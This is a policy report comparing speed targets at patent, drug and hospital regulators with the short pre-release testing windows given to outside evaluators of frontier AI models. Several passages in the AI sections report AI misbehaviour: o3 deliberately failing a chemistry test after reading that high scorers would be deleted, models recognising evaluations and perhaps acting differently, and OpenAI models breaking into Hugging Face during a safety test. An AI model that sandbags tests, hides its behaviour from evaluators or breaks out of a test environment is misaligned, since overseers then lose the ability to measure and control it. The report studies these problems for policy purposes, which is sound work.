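A speed target does the least damage when it removes idle time instead of working time. The patent office has tried both. Bonuses for prompt work made senior examiners faster without making their decisions less accurate, while promotions that cut the hours per application led to more mistaken grants. Similarly, in a survey of FDA reviewers, far more objected to the six-month deadline than to the 10-month one. Only the patent data include a measure of accuracy, so the evidence for this condition is one strong case and one survey.

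Extra staff probably help too. The FDA sped up after it used industry fees to hire hundreds of people, and the patent office's error rate fell after examiners got more time. But other things changed at both agencies in the same years, so neither case isolates the effect. The NRC is now combining shorter schedules with fewer staff, and it is too early to see the result.

The formal default outcome influences which mistakes a hurried reviewer makes, but so does the amount of work each decision takes. Patent examiners granted more applications when they had too few hours for a whole case, and rejected more when they rushed to meet a quota on its last day. In both situations they made the decision that needed the least work at the time. At the EPA, a backlog grew after Congress stopped letting chemicals through when the review deadline passed, though officials also blame management. Evidence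 from two agencies therefore supports this condition. The drug studies can't test it because they leave out rejected drugs.

There is less evidence that applicants exploit the time pressure on reviewers. It consists mainly of patent examiners' complaints about heavily rewritten claims, and Cohen and colleagues found no sign that drug companies timed their applications to get a lenient review.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that checking finished work should make a speed target safer. But nobody has compared similar regulators with and without good checks, so for now this condition rests on theory and on the patent office's poor example. Hospitals offer better evidence, but only about what happens when nobody checks the recorded times.

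### England's four-hour limit

In 2000, the British government announced a four-hour limit on how long patients could spend in emergency departments. By the end of 2004, hospitals in England had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and in 2010 the government lowered that share to 95%. In the 2011–12 financial year, a hospital that fell below 95% in any week paid about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, but earned only about $140 for treating an average patient.

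Gruber and colleagues studied 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They had no systematic records from before the four-hour limit and no comparison hospitals without it, so they used the numbers of patients who left before three hours or after six hours and 40 minutes to estimate when the others would have left without the limit. More than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the limit, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' summary of the research, *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*.

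The effect on deaths is harder to estimate, because the limit changes which patients leave before four hours. Patients who need longer stays tend to be sicker, so moving some of them forward would raise the death rate in the earlier group even if their care stayed the same. The researchers therefore calculated the rate to expect from the new mix of patients:

expected death rate = *ρm*₁ + (1 − *ρ*)*m*₂

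Here *ρ* is the share of patients leaving between three and four hours who would have left by then even without the limit. The limit made the others leave earlier. The estimated death rates without the limit are *m*₁ for the first group and *m*₂ for the second. The actual 30-day death rate was 0.4 percentage points lower than expected.

The patients who moved and those who still overstayed were similar in age and equally likely to have come by ambulance, as the method assumes. Those who moved had slightly more past illness, which would make the estimated benefit too small.

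| Outcome | Estimated effect of the limit |
|---|---|
| Time in the department, all patients | 7 minutes shorter |
| Time in the department, patients in the affected range | 21 minutes shorter |
| Time in the department, patients moved to before four hours | 59 minutes shorter |
| Hospital admissions | 12% more |
| Tests per patient | 5% more |
| Cost of care over 30 days | 5% higher |
| Deaths within 30 days | 14% fewer |
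| Deaths within a year | 3% fewer |

All rows after the first three also refer to affected patients. The extra admissions seem to have been mostly a way to meet the limit, since they brought no significant increase in procedures or time spent in hospital.

Gruber and colleagues estimate that the limit prevented 17,800 deaths within 30 days in 2012–13. The IFS summary, which counts deaths within a year, gives about 15,000, so most of the benefit seems to have lasted. Each extra year of life cost about $43,000, slightly above the range that Britain's health service usually accepts.

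Shorter waits explain the benefit better than extra admissions do. Across 36 diagnosis groups, deaths fell most where waits fell most, but larger increases in admissions did not go with larger falls in deaths. When wards were crowded, doctors admitted fewer extra patients, but the fall in deaths was about the same. Death rates fell most for conditions such as sepsis and stroke, where quick treatment matters, while cancer deaths did not fall significantly. Nearly half of the time saved came from the wait before treatment began, so the limit removed a lot of idle time.

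The estimated reduction in deaths is surprisingly large, however. The limit shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for those who left sooner because of it, so just over a third must have left sooner. If only they benefited, roughly one in 90 of them avoided death within a month because of an hour's shorter stay. *Scoping review of the effectiveness of 10 high-impact initiatives* cites British research that found one extra death for every 82 admitted patients who waited more than six to eight hours for a bed. Those patients waited longer and were probably sicker, so the estimated effect of the four-hour limit looks too high.

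Earlier research was also less favourable. *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* cites a systematic review that found no consistent improvement in clinical outcomes. The limit probably saved lives, but how many is much less certain.

### How hospitals gamed the limit

Bevan and Hood collected evidence of gaming from the early years of the four-hour limit. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the department was confident of seeing them within four hours, which could delay the ambulances in reaching the next emergency. Under a separate 12-hour limit on waiting for a bed, hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

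Extra staff help the patients who come that week, but they make the results a poor guide to the rest of the year. The same problem appeared in 2025. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine reports that waiting times improved during an incentive scheme in March and worsened again in April, even though fewer patients came.

The official times may also have been wrong. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, though probably not by enough to explain the whole gap. Inspectors also found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under their eight-minute target. Bevan and Hood complain that nobody systematically audited such figures. They recommend regular audits, in-person visits and some randomness in what inspectors check.

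Other researchers found less gaming. *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) used data from all 155 English hospital trusts and found dramatic improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of the side effects critics had predicted. That result doesn't rule out gaming, since the later study by Gruber and colleagues found the apparently unnecessary admissions. But it also estimated that staff had misrecorded fewer than 1% of times, so false records cannot explain most of the spike at four hours. In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), Bevan himself concluded that the targets had brought real improvements.

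New Zealand's experience suggests that gaming can increase over time. In 2009 its government told hospitals to deal with 95% of emergency patients within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examined stays recorded as 360 to 369 minutes at four hospitals. If staff record times accurately, about 10% of these should be exactly 360 minutes, the longest stay that meets the target. At one hospital the share reached 24%.

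All four hospitals gamed the six-hour target, some by moving patients to short-stay units before the time was up. Gaming increased after the hospitals had made their real improvements. Tenbensel and colleagues argue that a lack of independent checks made it possible, and they attribute the worst gaming to senior managers more than to frontline staff.

### When waiting is itself the danger

A single time limit for all patients can save lives in an emergency department partly because doctors do not always know who is in danger. A patient with sepsis may look like someone with a minor infection. The IFS summary warns that replacing the single limit with faster treatment for listed conditions could leave out patients whose illness is hard to diagnose.

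A doctor who runs out of time can also admit the patient, which is a fairly safe choice. Admission costs money, but it keeps the patient under medical care and lets specialists correct a wrong diagnosis. A drug reviewer has no similarly safe choice, because refusing an application to be safe may keep a useful drug from everyone who needs it, and a mistaken approval can harm everyone who takes the drug.

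An invented example shows when a faster drug review would be worthwhile. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, so approving it two months sooner would save about 167. Suppose also that if a hurried review missed a serious danger, the drug would cause 1,000 deaths a year for three years before the FDA withdrew it. The faster review then saves lives on balance only if it raises the chance of such a mistake by less than about 5.6 percentage points (167 ÷ 3,000).

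If an equally good drug is already on sale, approving a new one two months sooner has almost no benefit and doesn't justify even a small increase in risk. Speed is therefore most valuable for priority drugs. FDA reviewers also most often said they had too little time for these drugs, so hiring more reviewers would probably help more than extending the review deadlines.

The argument for speed is weaker for most permits, because the harm from delay usually builds up over months or years. A delayed permit can leave a forest exposed to wildfire or keep a coal plant running while its replacement waits, but a few more weeks of checking will rarely matter as much as an hour can to a stroke patient.

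A time limit cannot create the capacity to meet it, even in emergency care. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that hospitals in England last met the 95% target in 2013–14, but in 2025–26 dealt with 74.9% of patients in time. Between March 2021 and March 2025, the number of hospital doctors in emergency departments rose by 34% and the number of nurses by 23%, but waits did not improve to a similar degree. One likely reason is that wards are full, so emergency departments have nowhere to send patients. Extra staff help most when a staff shortage causes the delay, and this is probably true of regulators too.

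The A&E waiting-time limit may still do some good when hospitals miss it. The Health Service Journal analysis *Waiting times got worse at trusts that dropped A&E target* found that admitted patients waited longer on average at hospitals testing replacement measures than at those that kept the limit.

### Timing, review depth and harm

The evidence is strongest that speed targets change when reviewers decide, weaker that they reduce review depth, and weakest that they cause harm. Critics of the targets often treat these three claims as one.

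Targets almost certainly change the timing of decisions. When the deadline for drug reviews moved two months earlier, approvals did too. Patent examiners finish much of their work on the last day of a quota period, and many emergency patients leave the department just before the four-hour target. Environmental and nuclear reviews have also become faster, but other changes may explain part of that.

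The evidence that speed targets make reviews less thorough is strong for patents and mixed elsewhere. Patent examiners searched less as their hours fell. Under deadlines, the FDA consulted its advisory committees less often, and environmental impact statements became shorter, but neither change proves that reviewers missed anything important. Speed targets can also increase some kinds of checking. Emergency doctors ordered more tests under the four-hour limit, perhaps because testing patients let them decide sooner than observation would.

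The claim that targets cause harm has the least support, partly because it can mean two things. It can mean that hurried reviewers make more mistakes, which is well established for patents and more likely than not for drugs, but nobody has measured this for environmental reviews, chemicals or reactors. It can also mean that the mistakes outweigh the benefits of speed. For drugs they probably did not, at least in the first decade of deadlines and fees, and the four-hour limit probably did more good than harm while hospitals could meet it. The case for net harm is strongest for patents, where shorter examinations save the patent office money but competitors and customers pay for its mistakes.

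## How much time AI evaluators get and who sets it

Before a company releases an advanced AI model, it may let outsiders test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or evade human control. Unlike a new drug or reactor, which has to wait for a regulator's decision, the model usually comes out on the day its developer has chosen, even if the testers haven't finished. The developer's launch plans therefore mainly determine the evaluation window, which is the time between a tester's first usable access to a model and the date its findings are due.

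### Who tests AI models and what they can demand

Britain set up its AI Security Institute after the first AI safety summit in 2023. The institute tests the most advanced models for capabilities and risk of misuse (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, and neither body can make a developer hand over a model. CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, having already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic (Carvao, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, 2026).

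The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act through its AI Office, has more power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even so, developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, though it can act against the model afterwards.

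Independent organisations also test models. METR is a non-profit that specialises in evaluating AI models, and Apollo Research looks for dangerous capabilities and behaviour.

| Body | Basis of its access | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | None |
| CAISI (US) | Voluntary agreements | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | The Commission can restrict a model but does not approve it in advance |
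| METR, Apollo Research | Voluntary | None, but they can publish concerns or decline to give an assessment |

Because developers grant access voluntarily, it is hard for testers to insist on more time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that testers have to stay on good terms with developers, which leads to short testing windows and limited access. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, had made a related complaint in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024), saying that developers have a perverse incentive because they benefit when tests find fewer problems.

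AI companies have some interest in thorough testing themselves. CAISI says its work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later fixed, and a company that has to deal with an attack after launch may well wish it had tested for longer. But the company bears only part of the harm from a dangerous model, so it will tend to want less testing than the public would.

The US government has also shown that it can hold back a model without a licensing system. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a directive that forced Anthropic to take two leading models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. Jessica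 Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. These interventions may have temporarily kept risky models from the public, but they did not entitle CAISI to more time to evaluate later models.

### How long testers have had

Developers often mention outside tests in a "system card", the report they publish with a new model, but many don't say how long the tests lasted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the published figures. An AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain mistakes, although most quote the developer's or tester's own report.

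The last column below shows the number of weekdays in each window, based on exact dates where available. Outside testers may work at weekends, but weekdays are a better guide to staff time than calendar days.

| Model and launch date | Tester | Reported window | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work in one week | About 5 |
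| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | About 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | About 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | Less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | About 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | About 5 |
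| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | About 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | 6 |

The Claude models are Anthropic's and the others are OpenAI's. METR had three times as long with GPT-5 as with o1-preview a year earlier, while the UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days between November 2025 and February 2026. The list leaves out every test of undisclosed length, so it can't show what is typical. Older entries are also hard to compare with recent ones. For example, OpenAI's outside testers had about two and a half months with various versions of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, but the system card doesn't specify how long any one tester had.

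OpenAI's system card says METR's work on o3 and o4-mini spanned 15 days, while METR's own report says three weeks. METR may have included preparation or writing time that OpenAI left out.

The calendar length of an access period can also overstate the time evaluators had for testing. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the launch on 7 August, but delivered its preliminary results on 1 August. It is unclear whether METR still had access during the final week. CAISI's one-week window for Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave or get round its safeguards.

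Less public information is available about models released since April 2026. Some testers told Axios in July that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Like patent examiners, testers have an interest in asking for more time, but the figures from early 2026 support their account.

For some recent models, a tester may have had no access at all. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations in September without giving it to the UK institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes this as part of a pattern, as Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing twice within a month.

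### What testers leave out when time is short

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post written before the institute changed its name in February 2025, estimates how long different kinds of testing take.

| Level of testing | What it includes | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
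| Standard | Manual attempts to bring out a model's abilities, new attacks, some expert testing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, and sometimes experiments on how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

By these estimates, three working days would be enough to run the light tests on Opus 4.6 but not to check and report the results properly. The institute may have got faster since then, because it can reuse tests and software from earlier models. But automation saves less time on expert work, where people must explore the model's behaviour and decide what to try next.

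The levels also run in sequence. A worrying result in the automated tests is supposed to trigger the standard tests, and a worrying result in those triggers the elevated tests. Testing a model that raised concerns at each stage could therefore take a month or more. A short, fixed window is most harmful in these cases, because the most alarming models need the most follow-up work. A voluntary tester that needs longer can only ask the developer for more time.

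Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, is one of the first things to suffer when time is short. Testers try different instructions, give the model software tools, or build programs that let it attempt a task repeatedly. A model may fail with the first set-up and succeed with the tenth. The UK institute admitted in the same post that it was far from being able to claim that its tests reached the limit of what a determined user could achieve.

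*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers with more time are less likely to miss a dangerous ability or to mistake a lucky result for one, because they can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and run them again. The first error is probably more common in a rushed test. If a model breaks into a realistic test network once, testers know that it can, but a few failed attempts are weak evidence that it can't.

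Testers often attach caveats to hurried work. METR noted that it tested o3 and o4-mini "over only three weeks", and that it did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week. Anthropic described the outside testing of Sonnet 4.5 as done at "fairly short notice" with a "very rapid turnaround". These caveats help specialists, but a reader who sees only that an outside organisation tested the model may assume a much deeper review.

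Apollo went further with Opus 4.6 and, according to Anthropic's system card, decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected that the necessary experiments would take significant time to develop. Apollo received one version of the model on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another the following Monday, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. That left at most eight weekdays for testing, and Apollo has indicated that its actual testing window was shorter.

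The decision probably gave the public a more accurate picture than a hurried favourable report would have. But Anthropic released the model anyway, which shows how little power the tester had.

Nobody knows how much these short windows have reduced accuracy. There seems to be no study of AI testers comparable to Frakes and Wasserman's work on patent examiners. O'Brien also says in *Evaluation Awareness* that Apollo, METR and CAISI lack the time and access for rigorous testing, but cites Charnock and colleagues for this, so the two sources are not independent evidence.

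### Why an hour of testing now gives less assurance

According to Pillay, the AI agents that METR tested on machine-learning research tasks in 2024 did best with between 30 minutes and two hours per task and then tended to get stuck. A short run could therefore capture most of what those agents could do. Current agents can keep making progress on their own for far longer, so each attempt takes up more of the evaluation window and uses more computing power.

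Access limits make this worse. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. This can quickly reduce what a test can find. Suppose, for example, that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, and that the developer's limits allow five attempts to run at once, day and night.

| Test | Attempts | Chance of seeing at least one success |
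|---|---|---|
| 1-hour task, 3 days | 360 | More than 99% |
| 12-hour task, 3 days | 30 | 45% |
| 12-hour task, 3 days, half the capacity | 15 | 26% |
| 12-hour task, 4 weeks | 280 | More than 99% |

In the second row, the testers would more likely than not report that the model failed every time, although a criminal with enough patience and money would eventually succeed. Running ten times as many attempts at once would help as much as adding days, because the testers could then finish 300 attempts in three days. A developer that cannot delay its launch could therefore partly compensate by raising the limit on simultaneous attempts.

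The example assumes that the model always tries its best, but some models can recognise a test and may deliberately do badly. O'Brien describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which the model o3 took a chemistry test and found a note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing set. If a model does this consistently, evaluators will learn no more from 280 attempts than from 30.

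In the UK institute's tests, Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but it openly mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The 80% figure would mean less if the model also often mistook real use for a test, and recognising a test does not prove that a model changed its behaviour. Still, testers can no longer assume that a model that behaves well in a test will behave the same way in real use. They have to read the model's reasoning, build more realistic tests and compare its behaviour across them, which takes time. This may be one reason Apollo thought it needed new experiments for Opus 4.6.

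Testers also have to replace tests that have become too easy. When every leading model scores about 95%, the scores no longer separate dangerous models from safer ones. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients had asked for a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. By comparison, Pillay reported in 2024 that running an existing evaluation could cost $1,000 to $10,000 per model.

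Testers could do this preparation before the window opens, so a short window does less harm if they have good tests ready. But new abilities may need tests that nobody has prepared.

### A minimum in Europe and a maximum in the United States

Two documents from 2025 give 20 business days as the time evaluators need. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, says at least 20 business days is appropriate "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", as miclchen quotes it. AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, says at least 20 are often necessary for "substantially novel systems".

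Neither is a strict minimum. Signing the EU code is voluntary, and its wording allows shorter tests in some cases. Shorter tests make sense for a small update to a model that testers already know well. However, the developer will often have to decide, before outsiders have tested a model, whether it is new enough to need a full evaluation, and the developer may have missed a surprising new ability. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code also requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means in practice.

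Most of the documented windows are well short of 20 business days. GPT-5 comes closest, as METR first got access 20 weekdays before the launch, but only about 17 before its preliminary results. Several tests took place before the code existed, and all took place before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, so the table does not show how developers behave under those powers.

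In the United States, the main rule on testing time sets a maximum. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to certain models for "up to 30 days" before releasing them to other trusted partners. That is about 21 business days, so the US maximum is almost the same length as the minimum that the EU code normally requires.

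An earlier outline of the order suggested a limit of 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). By the UK institute's estimates, 14 days would allow a standard evaluation, 30 days some deeper work, and 90 days experiments with human volunteers.

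In practice, the delay to a public launch may exceed 30 days. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public release usually follows the period when only trusted partners have the model. Testers could use that extra time if they kept their access. Partners' reports of problems would also be useful, although partners mainly use the model to protect their own systems.

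The order covers only part of what evaluators look for. A model falls under it if it passes a threshold for "advanced cyber capabilities", which the director of the National Security Agency decides through a classified process. A model with average hacking skills but unusual knowledge of biological viruses might not qualify. The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval before release.

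The government finished the framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the government was treating developers equally or using the full 30 days. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan also exempted open models. If an open model has dangerous abilities, testing it before release is especially valuable because anyone can download and modify it, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

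On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). An auditor who checks a company's controls may spot a rushed testing process, but checking controls is different from testing the model.

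In Congress, two Republican representatives proposed the FRONTIER Act in July with Democratic support. It would require independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Senators were also negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A power to block releases would give testers' findings much more weight, but it would also increase the pressure to finish quickly, since each extra day of review could delay a product.

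### When one government tests before another

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan, a senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This concern is reasonable if a model can find flaws in government networks faster than officials can fix them.

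When two teams test a model in sequence, each gets less time than if they had tested it simultaneously. Suppose a developer has a model ready 30 days before its launch. If American testers take 25 of those days and British testers wait for them to finish, the British have five days left. If both start at once, each can have the full 30. The two teams can also catch each other's mistakes, since they use different tests and experts.

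The Trump administration reportedly reversed the request in October. The Straits Times, citing the Telegraph, reports that American developers can again give the UK institute early access. The institute still depends on their willingness. The episode showed that a foreign government could shorten the institute's evaluation windows without a change in British law.

### Counting the models tested

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to Carvao. The UK institute's early post also reports how many models it had tested, along with its team's size and the software it had built. These totals show that the bodies are active and that developers trust them with unreleased models, which neither body could be sure of when it started.

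The number of models tested is a poor measure of review depth. An evaluation body with 120 weeks of staff time a year could carry out 40 evaluations that each take three staff weeks, or ten that each take 12. By that measure, the first programme would look four times as productive. The patent office adjusts its counts for the complexity of the technology, but a simple total treats three days of automated tests and a month of expert work as equal.

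Counting evaluations could also discourage testers from turning down a testing period that is too short. A body that accepts three days with a model can add an evaluation to its total, but it may have nothing to add if it declines to give an assessment, as Apollo did. Neither CAISI nor the UK institute is known to have an output quota, so this is a risk rather than a documented problem. But bodies that need public money and developers' cooperation have good reasons to keep the total rising.

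### Why developers keep windows short

Some of the reasons are practical. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluations take up the time of the developer's staff, who have to set up access, answer questions and oversee the work. Longer tests can also delay releases, and a delay of a few weeks may be expensive for a company whose competitors release new models every few months.

Security is another concern. Testers who can examine or modify a model may learn how it works, and those who work for several companies could unintentionally pass ideas between them. Attackers could also learn from a leak how to get round the model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce these risks with temporary accounts, secure document rooms and access that lets testers study a model's internal workings without obtaining a copy. These precautions add to the initial cost of an evaluation,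 but much less to the cost of a second or third week.

Testers also face a trade-off between starting early and testing the finished product, because developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch. METR, for example, had seven days with an earlier version of GPT-4.5. If a tester starts a month before launch, the results may not apply fully to the released model, but if it waits for the final version, it may have only a few days. A developer could ease the problem by giving testers an early version for most of the work and the final one for a shorter check, although the last changes could still have unexpected effects.

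Delay can also harm the public. The executive order aims to get powerful models to trusted partners early so they can find and fix flaws in hospitals, banks and other essential services before attackers exploit them. According to Carvao, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wants government reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks" and warned that a bloated bureaucracy would hurt the United States in the AI race. That range covers almost the whole dispute, since a few days would rule out most expert testing and a few weeks would come close to the European figure.

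Hobbhahn now thinks the public launch is the wrong deadline. He argued in 2026 that a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal tests, before the public could use it. Axios links his argument to an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. Testing during training would give outsiders more time and separate much of their work from the launch date. But developers would have to share models at their most secret stage, and under voluntary arrangements they can still refuse.

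## Performance measures for AI evaluation bodies

An AI evaluation body can easily report how many models it tested and how quickly, but those figures don't show whether it would have noticed a dangerous one. Outsiders also need to know how deep its tests went and how often its findings were wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several ways to find out. Other measures follow from the regulators' experience, but nobody seems to have tried them at an AI evaluation body. The tables below label a measure "published" if somebody has proposed it for AI testing and "inference" if it rests on experience in other fields.

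Brundage and colleagues also warn that once a measure becomes a target, people work on the measure instead of the goal behind it (Goodhart's law). A body should therefore publish these figures together and avoid tying anyone's pay to any one of them.

### Timeliness

Most regulators measure timeliness to discourage lateness. But an AI evaluation body often has too little time to do its work, so its measures have to show when the time allowed was too short as well as when the work was slow.

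| Measure | Data needed | How someone could game it | Safeguard | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum window: working days from full access to the date findings are due | Access logs, agreed dates | A developer offers many days of slow or partial access | Count only days with full access | Published |
| Full-access start: the day everything on an agreed access list works | Checklist signed by both sides | The body calls access incomplete to hide its own delay | Also publish the time since the developer's first offer | Inference |
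| Clock stops: days when testing could not proceed | Log of each stop and its cause | Each side blames the other | Both sides sign each entry; publish times with and without stops | Inference |
| All completion times, not a percentage on time | Start and end dates for every model | The body splits a slow case in two | Register each case before it begins | Inference |

The EU code's 20 business days is a reasonable minimum for testing a new model, but it shouldn't become the maximum, because testing should run longer when early results are worrying. The AI Security Institute says it is an open question how well quick tests predict the results of deeper ones, so finding no problems in the first week is a poor reason to stop early.

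Both sides need to agree beforehand on what "full access" means, and Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access that could supply a definition. At the lowest level, testers can question the model, read its written reasoning, turn off its safety filters and use a version without safety training. At the middle level, they can also retrain the model on their own data and see the probability it assigns to each possible next word, which gives more precise results from fewer attempts. At the highest level, they can also examine the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest when a release decision depends on the results.

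The FDA and the NRC start some of their review clocks only after accepting an application as complete. If AI testing followed the same rule, a broken connection would not use up the evaluation window.

A clock stop helps testers only if the end date moves as well. If they lose four days of access and the launch date stays the same, the log is more accurate but they have no more time. The testing agreement should postpone the deadline for findings, and any release that depends on them, by one day for each day lost. If the developer changes the model during the window, the agreement should also give testers time to repeat any tests the change could affect.

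The percentage of tests finished on time can hide differences in when testing ends. Suppose two bodies each test 12 models a year and finish 11 of them within 20 days, so both report 92% on time. One finishes those 11 between day 11 and day 19, while the other finishes nine of them on day 20. This clustering suggests that the second body stopped testing because of the deadline, not the evidence. With only 12 tests a year, a body can publish how long each one took.

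### Depth

| Measure | Data needed | How someone could game it | Safeguard | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned tests completed, weighted by planned hours | Test plan written before access, log of changes | The body plans only easy tests | An outside expert approves the plan; the body lists every test it dropped | Advance plans published; weighting is an inference |
| Hours of expert work | Time sheets by type of work | Staff work slowly or inflate their hours | Publish the hours but set no target | Published as a research question |
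| "Could not conclude" as an accepted finding | A finding and reason for each risk | The body avoids hard judgements | State what would settle the question; re-review some of these findings | Reporting of gaps published; counting the case as finished is an inference |

The share of planned tests completed means little unless the body writes its plan before it sees the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to specify in advance what they are measuring and to document any changes they make to the procedure along the way, why they made them, and how the changes affected the results. Brundage and colleagues also favour registering plans beforehand, but they want testers to be free to follow up unexpected problems. A body can do both if it allows changes to the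 plan and logs them.

Weighting tests by planned staff hours matters because automated tests are numerous and take little staff time. Suppose a plan has 40 automated tests that need two staff hours each and ten expert tests that need 24 hours each. A body that finishes only the automated tests has completed 80% of the tests but only 25% of the planned hours (80 of 320). Using planned hours instead of hours spent also avoids giving credit for working slowly.

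The International Network's guidance warns that heavy automation also leads evaluators to focus on abilities that a machine can easily score. It recommends checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

Expert hours are a crude measure, but they would reveal differences in depth that a count of evaluations hides. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy listed how to measure human effort in evaluations accurately as an open question. A target for hours would be a mistake, because better software can reduce them without making a test worse. Publishing the hours should be less controversial. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says an evaluation should disclose the resources available to testers.

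A body that counts only firm conclusions gives its staff a reason to reach them too soon. It should therefore count "could not conclude" as a finished finding, and do so for each risk separately, because testers may be confident about a model's knowledge of chemistry but unsure whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Brundage and colleagues propose that the audit report list any risks the auditor left out and the reason, such as limited resources or denied access.

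Such findings will probably be common when time is short. According to UK AISI, France's evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to work out first which results would affect a decision. A test that could change the release decision should then come before one that only completes a set.

### Accuracy

| Measure | Data needed | How someone could game it | Safeguard | Origin |
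|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random re-review by a second team | Both teams' findings on the same version of the model | Managers choose easy cases, or the second team copies the first | An outsider draws the sample; the second team cannot see the earlier result | Published |
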